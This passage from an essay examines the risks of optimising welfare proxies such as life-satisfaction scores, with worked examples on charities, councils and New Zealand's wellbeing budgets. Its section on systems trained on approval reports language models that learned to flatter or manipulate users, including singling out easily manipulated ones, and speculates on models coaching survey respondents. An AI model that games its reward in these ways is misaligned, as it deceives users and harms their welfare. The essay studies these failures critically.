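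GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse, and believes that its scrutiny of each charity already reduces it. It also multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks a full correction on top of this would count the same problem twice, but doubts that examining charities one at a time deals with the effect of choosing among them.

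### Errors with heavy tails

If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a higher score always implies a higher expected true effect, even if only slightly. This may not hold if a few errors are enormous. Suppose 1,000 programmes have true effects spread evenly between 0 and 1 point. Evaluators measure 990 of them exactly, but a mistake in the analysis adds 5 points to the score of each of the other ten, which are otherwise typical.

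If a funder supports the 100 programmes with the highest scores, it gets the ten programmes with mistaken scores and 90 of the best programmes, with an average true effect of 0.91. If it supports only the top ten, it gets just the ten with mistaken scores, and the average true effect is 0.5, no better than choosing at random. If the mistakes had instead occurred in the ten worst programmes, perhaps because badly run programmes also keep bad records, the average for the top ten would be close to zero.

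A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an optimiser that accepts only options whose measured value is above a threshold, and keeps raising that threshold. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

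*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For errors with very heavy tails, it suggests a rough limit on how selective an optimiser can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no welfare measure comes near that.

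These limits probably don't apply to average life satisfaction itself, because on a 0 to 10 scale no score can be wrong by more than 10 points. Errors in WELLBYs per dollar have no such ceiling. Evaluators calculate this figure by multiplying several uncertain factors and dividing by a cost, which tends to produce a few very large errors. If true cost-effectiveness varies just as widely, a very high estimate can still be good evidence of high cost-effectiveness. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that how errors relate to true values also matters. In one of its examples, large errors mostly occur where the true value is low, and optimisation then drives the true value towards zero. The fall is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so light tails alone don't guarantee safety.

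### Goodhart's law

So far the optimiser has only chosen among existing scores, but its choices can also change how the measure relates to welfare. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

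David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens in a 2018 paper.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for error, as in the optimiser's curse.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Among people with demanding jobs, those with more free time may be more satisfied, but a planner who maximised free time would end up with mass unemployment.
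- Causal: the optimiser changes something that goes with welfare but doesn't produce it. If married people are more satisfied partly because satisfied people are more likely to marry, paying couples to marry will achieve less than the survey data suggest.
- Adversarial: other people change their behaviour because the measure now matters to them. For example, a charity that needs high scores might coach its patients before the survey.

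Shrinking the scores corrects only the regressional form. A randomised trial deals with much of the causal form, but a trial of a few hundred people can miss what happens when a government applies a policy to everyone. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, gives the example of the stigma of unemployment. Reducing it would make unemployed people feel better, but the stigma may also push them to look for work and so help a country afford generous benefits. Stutzer adds that researchers often run trials where they expect the largest effects, with the most motivated participants. The top-scoring programme can therefore have a smaller effect elsewhere, even if the first estimate was exactly right.

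### Rewarding one task among several

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one task perfectly.

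Suppose an adviser in a job centre has ten hours a week to divide between making clients feel better now and giving them training that will help them in later years. An exit survey measures only the first benefit. If each task produces welfare equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, the best split is five hours each, which produces 2.24 from each task and 4.47 in total. An adviser on a fixed salary who cares about the clients might choose that split. With a large bonus for the survey score, the adviser spends all ten hours on the first task. The survey score then rises by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, while total welfare falls by 29%.

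A government that maximises the answer to a single wellbeing question could misdirect its spending, even if nobody is paid a bonus for raising the answer. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a blog post by Miles Kimball, includes a passage on this problem that he, Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper and Ori Heffetz cut from a published paper. A question may track welfare well today and still give the wrong weight to some of the things people care about. Because budgets are limited, a government that targets the question will favour whatever raises the answer most and neglect what the answer undervalues. If people's satisfaction reflects too little of their concern for the future or for people abroad, the government will spend too little on education and foreign aid.

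The evidence that life satisfaction gives the wrong weights comes partly from an earlier study by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, which asked people to choose between hypothetical options and to predict which would make them happier or more satisfied. People were more likely to choose the higher-income option than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied. Kimball and his co-authors conclude that wellbeing questions probably undervalue consumption, whereas traditional economic indicators overvalue it.

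A hedonist can reply that these people were choosing badly, and that a government should maximise their happiness anyway. The study therefore counts against the single question mainly for people who think that welfare depends on what people want. Kimball and his co-authors suggest combining many questions into an index, weighted by the trade-offs people say they would make, though they accept that this raises other problems.

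### Officials and respondents

Once a wellbeing score affects budgets or elections, officials have a reason to influence the score itself. Stutzer says governments began to manipulate the British unemployment rate after it became politically important, and that the same has happened to measures of national income, poverty, crime and inflation. An office could report a rise in wellbeing without inventing any answers if it moved political questions away from the Cantril ladder or replaced web forms with phone interviews, and it could describe the change as an improvement in method.

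Respondents can also influence the score. Stutzer imagines a scheme that gives more money to regions with low wellbeing. Suppose each region receives £100 per resident for every tenth of a point by which it falls below the national average. If a fifth of the respondents in one region answer a point too low, its average falls by 0.2 and the region receives an extra £200 per resident. Respondents risk almost nothing by answering falsely, and Stutzer knows of no survey method that would make it in their interest to answer honestly. In a vote on a compulsory tax, by contrast, people who overstate what they would pay risk having to pay it.

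This part of Stutzer's argument is a prediction based on other indicators, not an observation about wellbeing scores. The prediction seems reasonable for a national target that affects funding, but less so for an anonymous survey in a charity trial, where patients rarely know what depends on their answers. The charity could still be tempted to manipulate the results to meet a funder's threshold.

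Stutzer also objects that maximising a score reduces citizens to "metric stations", although people value having a say. In an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, Benjamin Olken compared projects chosen by representatives with projects chosen by a direct vote. The projects were much the same, but villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with the choice. A wellbeing survey could in principle detect this benefit, which an analyst who compares only the projects would miss.

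### Adaptive preferences

Honest reports can also be misleading, because people may have adjusted their wishes to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared this with the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, so Elster distinguished this from learning what one really likes and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

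Amartya Sen argued that a measure of satisfaction can understate how badly off poor people are, because people with little hope of improvement often learn to take pleasure in small things. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so their health was very unlikely to be that much better than widowers'.

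An optimiser that uses self-reported satisfaction may give too little to the people who have adapted most to poor conditions, because their scores leave less room for improvement. It may also lower people's expectations instead of improving their lives, if that is cheaper. Suppose repairing a damp flat costs £1,000 and raises the tenant's satisfaction by 0.5 points, while a £50 course on accepting one's circumstances raises it by 0.3. The course produces 12 times as much satisfaction per pound, so a landlord maximising satisfaction per pound would offer the course instead of repairing the flat.

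Schooling may have the opposite problem, if it raises satisfaction in some ways but also teaches people to expect more. Stutzer mentions two studies of a 1972 British reform that added a year of compulsory school. One found that the extra year raised life satisfaction, and the other that it lowered it. If the second is right and higher expectations are the reason, many people would still want the extra year for their children.

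Changing people's expectations can be legitimate. Therapy often helps people judge their lives less harshly, and a hedonist has no objection to the course if the tenants really feel better. A critic of the course needs some standard besides the tenants' satisfaction, such as their health, their freedom, or what they would choose if repairs were on offer. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be.

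### Systems trained on approval

Developers of language models use human approval as an objective on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the language model's earlier behaviour, so that it keeps producing the kinds of responses for which the reward model's predictions are fairly accurate.

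Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is not enough if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, because a model could then earn very high rewards from rare, extreme responses without becoming any more useful. They looked for such tails in two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Scores for ordinary language-model text roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing that a language model could easily exploit. This is reassuring about those two models, but the paper's favourable results also assume that errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

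Even a perfect prediction of approval can be a poor guide to welfare if the system can change what people approve of. Suppose a user at first rates honest advice 7 and flattery 6, but after a month of flattery rates flattery 9 and honest advice 4. A system that maximises its total rating over a year will flatter the user from the start. This result is bad by the user's original standards but good by the later ones. In the 2024 paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the system ought to do in such cases. All of them either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be useful.

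El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a related point about testing. Recorded data can't show how a system changes its users, because recorded users don't change.

Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach models to manipulate users, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real people.

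A real example is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and nobody measured what the update did to users' welfare.

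Other research has measured effects on users more directly. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI system but were no better off as a result, and another in which flattering systems made people more dependent and less willing to help others. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people assigned to more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person social lives. They were also more likely to return to the chatbot, which a company maximising return visits would have counted as a success.

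### Proposals to train on wellbeing instead

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers would evaluate the system using these answers and existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, relationships and meaning, among other things. The follow-up answers would become training signals only "where validated".

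They describe three kinds of signal. The cheapest would score single responses for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone to see another person's point of view. A more expensive one would come from a second model, trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The most expensive would compare whole conversations by their results, such as whether people later regretted what they did.

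Ruan and colleagues propose a broader measure, with physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary components. It would divide the improvement an AI system causes by its costs and risks, and would prevent gains in one component from hiding serious losses in another. They say that nobody has validated the framework in a field trial, that its weights have no empirical basis yet, and that it isn't ready to serve as a reward function.

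Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a language model trained to raise wellbeing scores. Noise would be one obstacle to such training. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and one version of a system raises it by 0.1 points more than another, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would show which version was better, but not which of its thousands of responses had helped. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and see it as the reason developers fall back on quick signals such as approval.

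A language model would also be unusually able to influence the measurement, because it talks to respondents for weeks before they answer. It could raise scores without helping anyone by telling people that most users in their position feel like an 8, by lowering their expectations, or by making them want to please it. The model wouldn't need to plan this, because training would reinforce whatever responses came before high scores. This coaching would be harder to detect than a charity coaching its patients, which would have witnesses, because the model could vary it slightly across millions of private conversations.

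In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation of an imperfect objective will start to do harm, and that there should be a limit on how far they optimise it. Their main concern is loss of control over very capable systems, and the argument for that risk needs further assumptions. But a follow-up survey used as an objective has a milder form of the same weakness, since its scores would keep rising after users had stopped benefiting.

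### Compared with other proxies

Defenders of wellbeing measures can reply that every objective is a proxy, so anyone who rejects life satisfaction as a target will optimise another proxy instead. Stutzer, who opposes maximising wellbeing scores, agrees that they match people's own view of their lives better than income-based measures do. GDP omits informal care, among other things, and governments can manipulate it too. Anderson and colleagues make the same argument about language models. Companies already optimise for engagement and retention, and few check how this affects people's lives.

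Ranking charities without numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. As titotal points out, a funder who relies on gut feeling still tends to pick a charity they have overestimated, and gut feelings probably contain larger errors than calculations do.

The reply is convincing as an argument for measuring wellbeing, but less so as an argument for maximising it. A better measure can give worse results than a cruder one if people optimise it harder. In the example with the ten mistakes, the scores were exactly right for 99% of programmes, but choosing the top ten was still no better than chance. Few governments try to maximise GDP above all else. They argue about it and weigh it against health, security and re-election. A wellbeing score would be optimised much harder than GDP is if it replaced those arguments, or if a language model pursued it through millions of conversations.

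Unaided judgement also has an advantage over a ranking, because people can notice when a score no longer means what it used to. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trial with a small share of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the results were positive and it had no test for flattery.

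## Choosing when the measure is known to be unstable

A grant-maker may know that its welfare measure depends on the survey method, the spacing of the scale and the neutral point, and still have to spend this year's budget. It can avoid relying on a single version of the measure by taking four steps.

1. List the plausible versions of the measure, each with a complete set of assumptions.
2. Recalculate the ranking under each version.
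3. Drop any option that some other option beats in every version. If one option wins in every version, choose it.
4. Otherwise, choose among the remaining options by a rule written down in advance.

The first step takes the most judgement. Five assumptions with three values each give 3⁵, or 243, versions, which a computer can easily handle. But if the list includes every conceivable version, hardly any option will beat another in all of them. Kaiser and Lepinteur kept their measure of unequal steps, C, within a plausible range for a similar reason. An analyst who has already seen the results can also keep adding versions until a favoured programme stops losing. The grant-maker should therefore record its reasons for including each version before anyone calculates a ranking.

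### Three programmes and a shared bias

Suppose a council can afford one of three programmes. In trials, R raises the reported life satisfaction of 9,000 people by 0.15 points for a year, P raises that of 3,000 people by 0.40, and Q raises that of 1,200 people by 0.90. The council suspects that treated people exaggerate their gains out of politeness, by the same amount in every programme, but doesn't know how much. The table gives each programme's true total in WELLBYs for three possible amounts of exaggeration.

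| Over-reporting per person | R | P | Q | Best programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,350 | 1,200 | 1,080 | R |
| 0.05 points | 900 | 1,050 | 1,020 | P |
| 0.10 points | 450 | 900 | 960 | Q |

The order in the last row is the reverse of the order in the first. The total error is the bias multiplied by the number of people treated, so each 0.05 points of over-reporting lowers R's total by 450 WELLBYs, P's by 150 and Q's by 60. A shared bias therefore matters most when small gains are spread over many people. R is the best choice only if people over-report by less than 0.025 points, and few evaluators could rule out a bias slightly larger than that.

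Other errors would leave R in first place. A mistake in converting depression scores would change all three totals by the same proportion. If treated people had started rating their lives more strictly and under-reported by 0.05 points, R's true total would be 1,800 and its lead would grow.

### Options that lose in every version

Suppose a fourth programme, S, would raise the life satisfaction of 2,800 people by 0.40 points. Its totals are 1,120, 980 and 840, so P beats it in all three cases, which decision theorists call dominance. The council can therefore drop S without knowing the size of the bias. Comparing only their ranges would not reveal this, because S's range of 840 to 1,120 overlaps with P's range of 900 to 1,200. But the same bias applies to both programmes, so S never has its best result when P has its worst.

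Dominance is the least controversial of the rules because it requires no opinion about which version is most likely. It produces a partial ranking: P ranks above S, but P, Q and R are not ranked against each other. Sen's test of every plausible exchange rate between people works in the same way. A council can use a partial ranking to rule out some programmes, but several candidates often remain. The list of versions also has to be sensible, since one far-fetched version can be enough to stop a bad programme from being ruled out.

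### Rules for choosing among the rest

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. An option's regret under a given version of the measure is how far it falls short of the best option under that version. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across versions is smallest.

| Over-reporting per person | Regret of R | Regret of P | Regret of Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
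| None | 0 | 150 | 270 |
| 0.05 points | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.10 points | 510 | 60 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 510 | 150 | 270 |

The council would choose P, which is never far from the best. It doesn't need probabilities, and adding cases between 0 and 0.10 wouldn't change its choice, because the totals change in a straight line with the bias and the largest regret is always at one end of the range. Changing the ends could matter. If the council ruled out a bias of 0.10, R and P would tie, each with a largest regret of 150. If it could scale each programme down in proportion to its funding, it could reduce the largest regret to 127.5 by giving 85% of the money to P and 15% to R.

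Minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a leaflet campaign appears to raise the life satisfaction of 40,000 people by 0.045 points. It would produce 1,800 WELLBYs if people report accurately but none if they over-report by 0.05, so its largest regret is over 1,000 and the council would not choose it. But adding the campaign to the list changes the regrets of the other options. If people report accurately, the regret is now 450 for R, 600 for P and 720 for Q. R's largest regret is still 510 while P's has risen to 600, so the council would switch from P to R.

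A council that maximises expected value avoids this problem. It gives each version a probability and compares the average totals. With equal probabilities, the averages are 900 for R, 1,050 for P and 1,020 for Q, so P wins again. If the council is 70% confident that people report accurately and gives the other two versions 20% and 10%, R wins with 1,170, against 1,140 for P and 1,056 for Q. This rule uses evidence about which versions are likely, but there is often little of it. Using equal probabilities when evidence is lacking is not neutral, because an analyst can double the weight of an assumption by listing two slight variants of it.

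Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that is good enough. One way to apply it here is to set a target and pick the programme that would still meet it under the largest bias. For a target of 900 WELLBYs, that is Q, which meets it with a bias of up to 0.15 points. For 1,100 it is P, and for 1,200 it is R. The rule needs no probabilities and no upper limit on the bias. It works well when the target has an independent basis, such as what the money would achieve elsewhere. Without one, setting the target is an indirect way of choosing the programme.

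Expected value seems the better rule when evaluators have some evidence about the size of an error, as they sometimes do for polite answers. Minimax regret is more useful when they know only how large the error might be. If the two rules disagree, the council knows that its choice depends on how likely it thinks each version is.

### Therapy and bed nets under these rules

StrongMinds' therapy and bed nets have been compared in different units, so we can express each regret as a percentage of the best option. In the Happier Lives Institute's 2023 estimate, therapy produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and bed nets 74 with a neutral point of 0.5, but therapy produced only 11.0 QALYs to bed nets' 16.7. Bed nets are at most 4% behind and therapy is up to 34% behind, so a donor using minimax regret would choose bed nets. With a neutral point of 2, bed nets produce only 49 WELLBYs and are 36% behind.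 If the donor also considers this version, they would choose therapy, because its maximum regret is 34% and that of bed nets is 36%.

A donor shouldn't rely heavily on a choice that depends on two percentage points of regret. The institute's revised estimate of what therapy achieves, 40 WELLBYs, is more useful here than a more sophisticated decision rule, because it puts bed nets first in all three versions. They stay ahead in WELLBYs unless the neutral point is above about 2.5.

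### Safeguards against errors nobody listed

A decision rule covers only the versions on the list. The safeguards below can also help with errors that nobody thought of.

| Safeguard | What it can catch or limit | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second measure kept out of the objective | Scores that rise while lives stay the same | Harm that neither measure covers | Extra data |
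| A fresh sample after the choice | Lucky errors in the winner's first result | Any bias that recurs in the new sample | Another survey, and delay |
| Rights and minimum standards as constraints | Serious harm that the score leaves out | Harm just inside the limits | Benefits that the limits rule out |
| Several indicators in place of one | Neglect of things that one question omits | Errors that the indicators share | Disputes over weights |
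| Limits on departures from familiar options | Large errors in unfamiliar conditions | Faults in existing programmes | Slower improvement |

A second measure, such as days off sick, might help the council choose between its three programmes. Fresh samples would not, because new participants would be just as polite. If Q's participants took fewer sick days than its control group and R's did not, the council would have some reason to doubt R's scores. This evidence would be weak, because a real gain of 0.15 points may be too small to affect sick days. It would also be useful only while no funding depended on sick days, because otherwise programmes would have a reason to influence them too.

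Barrington-Leigh (2021), in *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, proposes that governments maximise life satisfaction within physical limits on activities such as emissions, mining and fishing. Nobody can predict how soil erosion or groundwater loss will affect life satisfaction many decades from now, so a government would first stop the damage from growing and then adjust the limit as ecological evidence came in, without having to calculate an ideal level.

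One objection is that an unnecessary limit could reduce welfare as much as the damage it was meant to prevent. Barrington-Leigh replies that predictable limits encourage innovation, and that material conditions matter less than people think. Projected changes in income and healthy life expectancy by 2050 would probably move the world's average life satisfaction by less than one point, while plausible changes in a few non-material conditions account for a range of nearly 3.5 points. However, this second reply relies on the scores whose stability is in doubt. If people use the scale more strictly as they get richer, the scores understate the value of material progress. A world average is also a poor guide to the effect on a fishing village that bears most of the burden of a quota.

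Using several indicators helps less if someone combines them into one index. Burger and colleagues point out that a composite index lets a gain in one area make up for any loss in another, so an optimiser can still neglect whatever is expensive to improve. Barrington-Leigh criticises an index of the United Nations' development goals that adds up 100 numbers as if all were equally important, and would instead weight indicators by how strongly they affect life satisfaction. Those weights have a clearer basis, but any faults in the life satisfaction data carry over to them. A government could avoid choosing weights by setting a minimum for each indicator, which turns the indicators into constraints.

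### Whether wellbeing budgets changed decisions

New Zealand was the first country to formally call its budget a wellbeing budget. It produced five, from 2019 to 2023, as Ortynsky, Farag and Mou (2025) describe in *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*. They interviewed 22 people in central government about why the country adopted the policy, and note that very few studies of it exist.

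New Zealand's Treasury used a framework with 12 areas of wellbeing and no rule for weighing one against another, so the government was not maximising a single score. The Cabinet chose five priorities. Gaukroger (2025), in *Budgeting for Wellbeing*, describes real changes in how departments worked. The 2019 budget gave the priorities new spending equal to 5% of total expenditure, and ten agencies prepared a joint bid on family and sexual violence. Departments also had to find 1% of their existing budgets that they could move to better uses. They identified about NZ$2 billion, of which the Cabinet approved around NZ$700 million.

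It is much less clear that the wellbeing measures changed which proposals got money. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *Wellbeing budgets and the environment* (2021) reviewed how officials handled environmental proposals in the first three wellbeing budgets and found "little evidence that anything much has changed". When the Treasury advised against a proposal, it almost always gave the reasons it had traditionally used to control spending. The Commissioner saw no sign that officials had turned down any proposal because it might harm wellbeing. The main analysis behind the priorities also left out four of the 12 areas, including the environment, because the survey had no data on them.

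Environmental benefits are unusually distant and uncertain, so this may have been a particularly hard test, although the Commissioner thought similar problems were likely in health, education and social policy. The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) cites a broader assessment by Derek Gill, who concluded that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable difference to major budget decisions, though it had made some difference to a few small programmes. But the Treasury was arguing for repeal of the wellbeing requirements, and Gill's was the only assessment it cited on this point.

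By contrast, The Conversation's *Australia vs New Zealand* argues that public discussion of wellbeing after the earlier budgets contributed to higher spending on children and mental health in 2021. This is plausible, but a government with those priorities might have spent the money anyway. Gaukroger finds the policy's success hard to assess because the pandemic soon changed the government's priorities and a new government dropped much of the approach after 2023.

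The legal requirements were also easy to meet. A 2020 law made governments state wellbeing objectives and explain how these had guided the budget. The New Zealand Government's *Budget Policy Statement 2025* listed a stronger economy, better public services and disciplined spending as both its general goals and its wellbeing objectives. From 1 July, the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* repealed the duty to explain how wellbeing objectives had guided the budget. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), the finance minister, Nicola Willis, said that the Treasury would no longer have to report on wellbeing, and that a strong economy and better public services would improve it.

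Experience elsewhere is similar. Gaukroger finds little evidence that dashboards of indicators change budgets for long on their own. Iceland based a five-year fiscal strategy on its wellbeing priorities, but Gaukroger thinks steps outside the budget, such as coordination by the prime minister's office, probably achieved just as much. All of this evidence concerns indicators that ministers were free to ignore, so it can't show what would happen if a government strictly followed an unstable score. A finance ministry could test whether its measure matters by having officials rank proposals before and after seeing the wellbeing estimates, and publishing both rankings.

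### Whether caution protects the status quo

The wellbeing approach in New Zealand applied mainly to new spending, while most of the existing budget continued with little scrutiny. Critics worry that robust decision rules would entrench this habit. Suppose a council replaces a programme only if the alternative wins in every version. If it already funds P, it will keep P, because R is better than P only if people report accurately, and Q is better than P only if they over-report by 0.10. A council that already funds R or Q will likewise keep its programme. Three councils with the same evidence would therefore keep funding different programmes just because they had funded them before.

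The critics are right about that rule, but its fault is that it requires the alternative to win in every version without requiring the same of the current programme. If each council treats its current programme as one more option, all three choose P under minimax regret. Ending a programme can lead to redundancy payments and interrupted treatment, and the council can include these in the totals.

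Limits on departures from familiar options favour the status quo by design. They do less harm if they restrict the speed of change rather than its eventual extent. For example, a council could move a tenth of its budget from R to P each year and stop if P's results in fresh samples were disappointing.

Uncertainty is also a reason to pay for better evidence. With equal probabilities for the three sizes of bias, P produces 1,050 WELLBYs on average. A council that learned the true bias before choosing would get 1,350, 1,050 or 960 WELLBYs depending on the bias, an average of 1,120. The extra 70 WELLBYs are worth about £1.1 million at the British value of £15,920 each, so the council could justify a substantial study of how much patients exaggerate. It should still fund P while it waits, because a year with no programme would lose far more WELLBYs than the study could gain.
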